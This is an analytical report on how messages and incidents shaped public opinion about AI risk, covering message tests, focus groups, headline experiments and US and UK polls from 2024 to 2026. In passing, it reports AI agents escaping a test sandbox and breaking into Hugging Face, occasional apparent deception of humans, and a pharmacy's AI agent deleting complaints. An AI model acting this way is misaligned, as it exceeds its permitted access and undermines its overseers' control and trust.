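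According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They say they inferred these reasons from research in other fields and did not test them.

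The scores are relative, so campaigners can't tell from them how many people a message would move to act. Suppose a message about jobs would get six people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would get five. The extinction message could still come last in a forced choice, and its score would not show how small the difference was. It could also come last if nobody would sign anything. The researchers did not observe any action, and people in their focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

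The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations that want a public movement for AI regulation. The survey tested only three of the many possible messages about extinction, and it took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, when campaigners had fewer real cases to cite.

### The Hugging Face story in focus groups

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that Engagious, an American research firm, held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, which records the moments that persuade them or put them off.

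The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like "conjecture" in July now seemed real, including to conservatives.

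These focus groups can't show that the break-in story changed people's minds, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. If the August participants were already more worried, they would have reacted more strongly to any script. Press coverage of AI agents also continued between the rounds, and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own case in early August. It still makes sense that a real break-in would persuade people who distrust a businessman's prediction.

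Engagious also changed the script in other ways, any of which could have helped make catastrophe seem more plausible. It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had failed because users didn't think it applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The new script also admitted that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, and Engagious acknowledges that its wording may have prompted this.

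Focus groups are small, and the published summary gives neither the number of participants nor the dial scores. The "sizable persuasive effect" is therefore the firm's own judgement, which readers cannot check against a margin of error.

The account of the attack also slightly overstated the evidence. It described an OpenAI model that escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, but six days after the last session, the outside investigators reported that the agents had only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. A fair test would give randomly chosen groups the same script with the executives' warnings, with an accurate account of the attack, or with neither.

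Optimistic messages did not do well either. Engagious found that people doubted a script promising huge gains in health, food production and the economy. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations about AI on American voters and found much more agreement with calls for careful stewardship than with lavish praise. In the most popular positive quotation, Altman predicted enormous gains from faster scientific progress; 38% agreed and 18% disagreed.

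### An evening with Nate Soares

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a survey in which audience members were given the same questions before and after the event, including how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

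About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. Of these, 54 did not change their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people had chosen from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. A few people moving up one range were enough to raise the median by 20 points.

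People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Among those who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This could mean the arguments are most persuasive to people who haven't heard the counterarguments, but ten experts are too few to tell. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so the talk might have affected how much people thought they had known.

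The main difficulty is that attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of those matched already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey compared each person with themselves, so their unusual starting views can't explain the rise. But people who choose to attend such a talk may be more open to its argument than others, so a general audience might have moved less, or even in the other direction.

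Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. No comparison group attended a different talk. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot that Wilson described on the EA Forum, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. Participants could have said this out of politeness, and there were no earlier answers to compare with.

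### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics share Nirit Weiss-Blatt's worry that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people on Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

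Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

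Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third, which suggests that the headlines did not distract people from those harms. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

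One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. It also did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and in which each person rated every outcome instead of one of each kind. The difference in that experiment was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance.

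The experiments support Hoes and Gilardi's claim that extinction stories "do not distract", but only for readers' beliefs just after they read a few headlines. Many critics are more concerned about what newspapers print, which research gets funded and how politicians spend their time, which the experiments don't address. For example, a minister who worries equally about bias and extinction may have time for a bill on only one of them.

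### Effect sizes and fading

These studies used different scales, so comparing their results requires a common unit. Researchers usually divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

Take the two headlines about the pharmacy whose AI agent deleted 4,000 complaints. Suppose that 400 people, chosen at random, read the "rogue AI agent" version and 400 read the version that blames the pharmacy. All of them then rate their worry about AI from 1 to 5. The first group averages 3.5, the second averages 3.2, and the standard deviation in both is 1.2. The effect size is

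(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 1.2 = 0.25 standard deviations.

By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With an effect of 0.25, a randomly chosen reader of the "rogue" headline would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the headlines had the same effect. The 95% margin of error on the 0.3-point difference is

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.17 points,

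so the true difference probably lies between 0.13 and 0.47 points.

If the standard deviation was also about 1.2 in the real studies, the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on perceived catastrophic capability was about 0.2 standard deviations, and Doomsday readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by about 0.3 after they read several pages rather than a few headlines. Hou and colleagues had about 360 people in each of their combined wording groups, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations but not one of 0.1.

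The studies measured all these effects minutes after people read the text, when it was fresh and nothing had contradicted it. Later, people forget details, hear other views and return to their own concerns. None of the studies of messages about AI tested people again later, so the best evidence on how such effects fade comes from research on persuasion by chatbots.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The chatbot that praised social media improved opinions of it by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only 14% of the AI's effect remained at a later follow-up. About four and a half months after another experiment, there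 was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate to charity. These studies used conversations, which are usually more engaging than headlines, so the effect of a news story might fade faster.

People in an experiment also have to read the text, which many would never see in ordinary life. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40% of these users, and the group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. After a single openly persuasive conversation, views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

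The same arithmetic would shrink the effect of the pharmacy headline. Suppose that 30% of the public see the "rogue" version, and that three-fifths of its 0.3-point effect survives for three weeks, as in the social media test. Average worry across the country would then be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05 points

higher than if those people had seen the other headline. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 0.07 points on that scale, so it would probably miss the change. Months of similar headlines might add up to something larger, but nobody has measured that.

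### Where the results agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that accounts of danger make people see more danger, at least for a few minutes. The Doomsday packet and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines both had this effect, and Soares's audience moved in the same direction. The effects were mostly modest.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction were the least likely to make people act, while Hoes and Gilardi found that such messages changed people's beliefs. Both findings can be true, since a person may come to think a catastrophe more possible and still care more about their job. Engagious's results support Trippenbach and colleagues' view that concrete dangers persuade better than abstract ones, but count against the advice to avoid mentioning catastrophe altogether, because a real incident may have made catastrophe concrete enough to discuss.

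Whether people believe warnings from insiders seems to depend on the speaker and the audience. Soares persuaded some of a sympathetic crowd at Harvard, while the AI executives' warnings did not persuade conservatives in the focus groups. The two studies also differed in almost every other way, so we can't tell from them whether the speaker, the audience or both mattered.

Hou and colleagues' result should make critics less confident that verbs such as "think" and "decide" mislead readers by themselves. It does not settle the argument over "rogue" headlines, because these can differ from plainer headlines in their facts as well as their verbs.

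Campaigners who alarm people enough to want AI safety tests could also make them doubt that the tests will work. Engagious's script used frightening material to build support for government measures, including tests of AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Engagious's participants supported these measures, but Doomsday readers ended up less confident that testing can prevent harm.

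## Whether incidents have changed what people think

The experiments measured readers' views within minutes of their reading a text. Researchers have to rely on polls to find out whether the break-in at Hugging Face changed what Americans in general think. At least nine organisations published polls on AI between late July and early October 2026. Most found widespread concern, and several found that it had grown. Hardly any of these polls can show whether the July incidents contributed to that concern.

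### Crediting a change to an incident

To attribute a change in opinion to an incident, a pollster has to ask the same question before and after it, ideally close to the event. Nothing else that could have had the same effect should have happened between the two polls.

Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, describes comparable opinion data on AI as rare, because most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time. A question asked for the first time can show how worried people are now, but not whether they were less worried before.

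Surveys can be published weeks after their interviews, so a survey that appears after an incident may not measure reactions to it. Three reports of Americans' doubts about AI appeared in the four weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. On 29 July, the news site Semafor cited a Gallup survey in reporting that Americans were turning more negative about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania published a survey on 10 August, and Pew published one on 18 August. But Annenberg and Pew had finished their interviews before the admission.

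Other causes are the hardest to rule out. A national news story reaches people all over the country at once, along with that month's other news, so there is no comparison group as there is in a survey experiment. Shortening the gap between the two polls helps, since less can happen in a week than in six months.

The incident also has no single date, because its details came out between 16 July and 26 August. The best date for separating before from after is 21 July, when OpenAI named its own models and the break-in became a major story.

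### The rise before July

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in everyday life, 37% felt both equally, and 9% were mainly excited. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The July incidents can't have caused any of this 15-point rise, because the survey ended before they happened. According to Tech Brew (2025), concern rose markedly between 2021 and 2023, when the release of ChatGPT made AI hard to avoid in the news.

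Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a more recent rise. In its survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Part of the increase came from people making up their minds, as the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%, which is still a substantial rise for less than a year.

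Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), written with Bentley University, describes a similar shift. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47%. However, the figure for all adults had been 40% in 2023, so the 2026 rise mostly reversed a two-year decline. Gallup's article doesn't give the interview dates, so it's unclear whether the 2026 figure comes from before or after July.

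The most useful baseline is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Annenberg interviewed a probability sample of 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March and 1,320 from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI's statement. Hugging Face's own notice was already public for the last four days of that round, but few respondents are likely to have seen it.

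The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% range for the change ran from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so opinion may not have moved. Annenberg also measured how individuals' views changed among the 1,241 people who took part in both rounds, which gives a more precise estimate. It found a fall of 1.4 points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance.

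Americans' concern was high by early July but may have stopped rising. This affects how to interpret later polls, because if concern had been climbing by a point a month, a September poll would have shown an increase even if OpenAI's models had never left their sandbox.

### The week after OpenAI's statement

YouGov, an online polling company that runs a regular poll with The Economist, came closest to a proper before-and-after test. In a survey of 1,604 adult citizens from 29 May to 1 June, 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). A second poll gave 1,559 people the same answer options from 25 to 27 July, four to six days after OpenAI's statement, and 63% thought so (YouGov, 2026).

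The margin of error on a change is larger than the margin on either poll, because chance can push the two results in opposite directions. For two separate samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. YouGov's margins were 3.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin on the change is

√(3.5² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.8 points.

The polls show a fall of 2 points, but they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. A surge of alarm in the first week would probably have shown up.

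YouGov also asked both samples whether they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. The share who said no fell from 75% to 73%, again within the margin of error. The share who said yes rose from 7% to 11%. The margin is smaller for answers that few people give, about 2.7 points here, so chance alone would not usually produce a rise this large. The rise followed a week of headlines about rogue AI, which one would expect to reduce trust.

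The change is weak evidence that the break-in improved AI's reputation for ethics. Rounding could account for nearly a point of it. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and Pew has found bogus positive answers in such polls, which matter most when the true figure is small. The result also illustrates the danger of searching a set of polls for one number that moved, because a journalist who found a 4-point rise in distrust might well have attributed it to OpenAI.

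The pace question is also weak because its results varied over a short period. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 14 May that 71% of respondents in an Economist/YouGov poll thought AI was developing too fast, 6 points higher than the same pollster found about two weeks later. The wording may have differed, but the gap is three times the size of the change between June and July.

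Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August and was under way when the news broke. Half were worried about AI, and 30% were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. Rutgers dates the 30% figure to "August 2026", but only one day of the survey was in August and 16 of its 28 days came before OpenAI's statement, so the figure mixes responses from before and after the news.

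Because of this overlap, the researchers could compare people who answered before 21 July with those who answered afterwards, using identical questions asked a few days apart. They would need to check that the two groups were alike, since early respondents may differ from late ones. The published figures combine both groups, and the increase in anger could have happened at any time in the previous 20 months.

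### September's polls

At least five polls on AI came out between 16 and 30 September. The last was another Quinnipiac poll, with the same title as the university's March report. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", then reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described this concern as "fear", although nearly half of the 73% were only "somewhat concerned".

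There is no earlier figure to compare with the 73%. In March, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Worrying about AI is different from thinking it might end humanity, so neither the 7-point difference nor the identical share who were "very concerned" (38% on both questions) shows whether concern has changed.

Quinnipiac did repeat its question about AI's effect on daily life. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 55% in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

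The margin of error on the 2-point difference depends on the two sample sizes. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. Quinnipiac's polls of adults are usually similar in size, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had 1,316 respondents in May, so it is reasonable to assume about 1,316 for September. For simple random samples, the margin would be

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,397 + 0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 1,316) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

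This is too optimistic, because weighting a sample makes the results less precise. Statisticians call the loss of precision a design effect. Allowing for it, Quinnipiac put its margins at 3.3 points in March and 3.4 in May, and combining those gives

√(3.3² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.7 points.

Quinnipiac measured a 2-point fall from March to September, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. It described the result as "little changed", which is fair, but the true change could have been anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. To measure a change of this kind to within 2 points, Quinnipiac would need to interview about 7,700 people each time.

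The table shows the questions that the same pollster asked before and after 21 July. The last column allows for the smaller margins of error on answers far from 50%. Its Quinnipiac figures assume the September sample size given above.

| Question | Before | After | Change in points | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (29 May–1 June) | 63% (25–27 July) | −2 | ±4.6 |
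| YouGov: do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 75% (29 May–1 June) | 73% (25–27 July) | −2 | ±4.2 |
| YouGov: trust AI to make ethical decisions | 7% (29 May–1 June) | 11% (25–27 July) | +4 | ±2.7 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (September) | −2 | ±4.7 |
| Quinnipiac: more good than harm in daily life | 34% (19–23 March) | 34% (September) | 0 | ±4.5 |

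Responses to these questions show no increase in concern. But the questions are all fairly general, and none is about AI systems escaping human control, the worry that the incidents seem most likely to have affected.

In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Of the respondents, 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about agents. The share more concerned about agents might have been lower in June, but there is no earlier reading to compare it with.

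The other September polls have the same limitation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. Futurism covered the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). "Now" implies that people were calmer before, and "terrified" is a strong word for respondents who chose "moderate".

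Many people were worried about extinction before the break-in. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (discussed in Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, The Argument magazine). In the Economist/YouGov poll that week, 22% agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, as Nate Soares's book argues, and 50% disagreed.

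The June figure of 27% and the September figure of about 67% are not directly comparable, because a person can think there is a moderate chance of extinction without thinking it likely. Someone who put the risk at 20% might reasonably have answered "not likely" in June and "moderate" in September, so the figures don't show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer.

### "Little changed" and "rising quickly"

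YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, just over a week before Quinnipiac described expected harm as "little changed". Both statements could be accurate, although they seem to conflict.

Reports may disagree about whether opinion has changed partly because they use different starting points. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life, 44% expected harm in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. A writer could truthfully report a 9-point rise over about 17 months by comparing the last figure with the first, or no real change by comparing it with the second.

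The questions also measure different things. YouGov's article highlights how many people consider the risks of AI "very serious", while Quinnipiac asks people to weigh harm against good. Suppose that in March, 55 people in 100 expect more harm than good, and 30 people, all among those 55, consider the risks very serious. By September, another 15 of the 55 also consider them very serious, and nothing else has changed. The share who consider the risks very serious has risen from 30% to 45%, but the share who expect more harm than good is still 55%. Quinnipiac's question would not show that people who were already worried had become more worried.

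Quinnipiac also asked about people's day-to-day lives. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work might expect it to do them more good than harm but still be alarmed to read that AI agents had attacked another company.

Answer options can make even larger differences than these. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 39% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good overall. The main reason is probably that Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. Quinnipiac offered no such option, so people in the middle had to pick a side or give no opinion.

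The same problem affects CNN's poll, which the research firm SSRS conducted and CNN released on 24 September. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026), three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about the rapid growth of AI, compared with the 52% who were more concerned than excited in Pew's June survey. This difference could exist without anyone having changed their mind. News Radio 1410's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026) gives the split in CNN's poll as 75% to 25%, which leaves no room for people who feel both equally. Pew would also have had 75% if 62% of its "equally concerned and excited" group had leaned towards concern when forced to choose.

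*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that in AP's October poll with the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The match could be a coincidence rather than a sign that opinion held steady for eight months, because 16% of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while AP's three answers add up to 99%. Forcing an answer from unsure people would normally raise at least one of the other figures.

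YouGov's July poll found no increase in concern in the first week. If concern did rise quickly by YouGov's measure, the rise either began later or affected only questions that YouGov did not ask in July. A delayed reaction is possible, since the most damaging details about OpenAI's supervision came out on 26 August, but by September people also had other reasons to worry.

### How many people had heard of the break-in

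No pollster seems to have published a figure for how many Americans had heard of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that figure, a lack of change in public opinion could mean either that the attack didn't worry people or that most of them never heard of it.

Annenberg asked a related question in June and July, before the story broke, and 76% of respondents said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 78% in the spring. The question was about AI in general, so the 76% probably includes many people who know about chatbots, job losses and fake videos but could not name an AI safety incident.

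The only direct evidence comes from Engagious's August focus groups, where most participants had never heard of the attack. If awareness was also low across the country, that would help explain why the polls stayed flat.

Suppose 30% of Americans had heard of the break-in by September. The smallest change Quinnipiac's two polls could reliably detect in the national figure was 4.7 points. For the figure to rise that much, the story would have had to turn about 16 in every 100 people who had heard of it into pessimists. That is a lot to expect from a news story, given the modest effects in most of the experiments. If it had changed the minds of 5 in 100, the national figure would have risen by 1.5 points, and the polls would almost certainly not have detected it.

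Some people had expected a real event to have a much larger effect. In Jain's discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. The July incidents are a weak test of this idea because the Supreme Court's decision directly affected millions of women, while the attack on Hugging Face affected a company that many Americans had probably never heard of and left its public models unharmed.

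A pollster could close most of this gap with one question, such as "Have you heard anything about AI models breaking into another company's computers during a test?" Some people would claim to have heard of it when they hadn't, as some did with Ipsos's invented politician. The pollster could estimate how many by also asking about a made-up incident. Still, a difference in opinion between people who had and hadn't heard of the attack would not prove that the story caused it, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it.

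### Jobs, electricity bills and warnings from the industry

Worry about jobs is the strongest rival explanation for the rise before July. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In Gallup's polling, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year. Pew Research Center (2026) noted in August that worry over job loss has appeared throughout its research on AI, including among workers and teenagers.

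Fear for jobs and expectations of harm grew over the same period and in the same polls. It is plausible that one drove the other, especially since messages about jobs did best in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues. But the polls can't prove it, because people who had come to dislike AI for another reason might also have become more willing to believe that it would destroy jobs.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, did rise. Annenberg found that the share of people opposed to new ones in their own area went from 48.9% to 60.6% between its two rounds. The nearly 12-point rise is far outside the margin of error, and it happened before OpenAI's statement. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed a data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as one of their reasons. In the spring, Annenberg found that 38% expected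 AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, while 14% expected a positive one.

Rogue agents can't explain the jump in opposition in Annenberg's second round of interviews, because the interviews took place too early. If they had taken place a month later, a commentator could easily have blamed rogue agents for the jump.

Annenberg's figures are also evidence that data centres don't explain general pessimism about AI. While opposition to data centres grew by 12 points, the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed level or fell slightly. People can apparently turn against a data centre near their home without changing their view of AI. This could change if the issue becomes more political, and Ortutay and Sanders reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

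Warnings from the AI industry are the strongest rival explanation for any rise in September. In the days before the Politico poll came out, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Landymore treats the poll as a sign of the public's response to such claims. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also linked the result to warnings from industry figures.

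At the time of September's polls, those warnings were more recent than the break-in, and they dealt directly with extinction, which Politico and Quinnipiac asked about. In the Politico poll, 26% thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt, so that suspicion, common in online threads in July, was a minority view among the public. Many others might take the warnings seriously, although conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups had not found AI executives persuasive.

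The incidents and the warnings may not be separate causes. If the events of July helped convince people in the industry to speak out, and their statements then alarmed the public, the incidents affected opinion indirectly. Kasperson and colleagues describe this kind of relay in their account of signal stations. Treating the warnings purely as a rival cause would then understate the effect of the incidents. Polls of the general public can't settle this, because it depends on why Amodei and others spoke when they did.

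The published evidence gives little reason to think that the July incidents caused a large, quick change in Americans' general opinion of AI. They may have had a small effect, or a larger one on specific fears about losing control of AI. The best way to find out would be for Annenberg to survey the same panel again. It surveyed more than 1,200 people twice before OpenAI's statement, so it could compare each person's new answers with their old ones.

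### Evidence from outside the United States

Most polls from other countries were taken only once, before the incidents. Britain is an exception, because two surveys there give a rough trend. Britain's national statistics office (ONS, 2026) surveyed adults in Great Britain from 3 to 28 June 2026 and found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse and 43% thought the two were equal. In the earlier British government survey that Dreksler and colleagues quote, the figures were 28%, 14% and 43%.

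If the two questions were the same, the share of pessimists grew by 10 points while the shares of optimists and people in the middle hardly changed. Most of that growth would match a fall in the share of people who gave none of these answers, from 15% to about 6%. Quinnipiac's American figures followed a similar pattern between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share without an opinion fell by 7 points. In both countries, some of the growth in concern may have come from people who previously had no view of AI, rather than from people who had been enthusiastic about it.

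An older Swiss study is closer to a before-and-after test. Researchers surveyed the Swiss public before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that people were less willing to accept AI afterward. This fits the increase that Pew found in the United States over roughly the same period. But the launch of a product used by millions is a much bigger event than a break-in at one company, and a lot else happened between the two surveys.

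Other surveys are useful mainly as baselines. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. The countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam, where polls on AI are less common. Just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. In a spring survey by King's College London, 55% of workers in Britain were not worried about AI replacing their own job.

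Repeating any of these surveys would help to separate the possible causes. People in Britain or India could read about the same break-in and the same warnings from AI executives as Americans, but they weren't going through an American election campaign in which data centres were an issue. If concern rose by a similar amount in all these countries, American politics would be an unlikely explanation, whereas a rise only in the United States would make the break-in an unlikely explanation.

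## Where experts and lay audiences disagree

AI experts expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they are more worried about some risks. They are more likely to think AI will damage elections, and they put a higher probability on a major disaster caused by AI.

### Overall benefit, jobs and harm

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared a probability sample of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts. Pew surveyed both groups between August and October 2024. The experts had written papers for, or presented at, one of 21 AI conferences. Pew could not weight their answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results represent only the experts who replied.

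Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. A newer survey found a much smaller gap. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected a positive effect.

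The experts' figures nearly match, so almost all of the difference is in the public's. One likely reason is that many of the panel's public members were keen participants in earlier forecasting research, who may be unusually interested in technology even after weighting. Americans are less likely to have warmed to AI, because other polls found them growing more worried over roughly the same period.

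The table shows how the gap changes direction. The first six rows give the share of each group that agreed. They come from McClain and colleagues' study, including its chapter on predictions, *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (Pew Research Center). The last row gives each group's median estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026.

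| Prediction | Experts | Public | More pessimistic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States | 56% | 17% | Public |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% | Public |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% | Experts |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% | Experts |
| AI will harm elections | 61% | 50% | Experts |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | Public |
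| Chance of an AI disaster by 2050 | 62% | 35% | Experts |

Experts and the public agreed about some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% expected fewer for journalists. Although many experts expected losses in several trades, 19% thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed overall, and a third thought it would make little difference. The public seems to have underrated the threat to truck drivers partly because 21% said they weren't sure.

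The last two rows report answers to different questions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Pew left people to decide what "major harm" meant, and someone might reasonably have counted mass unemployment or loneliness. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a single AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An expert could expect such an event at some point in 25 years and still think that AI will do humanity little harm overall.

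The public's figure is 35% in both rows by coincidence. In Pew's survey, 35 people in 100 thought major harm was likely. In the other survey, the median person gave a disaster a 35% chance, and so thought it probably wouldn't happen.

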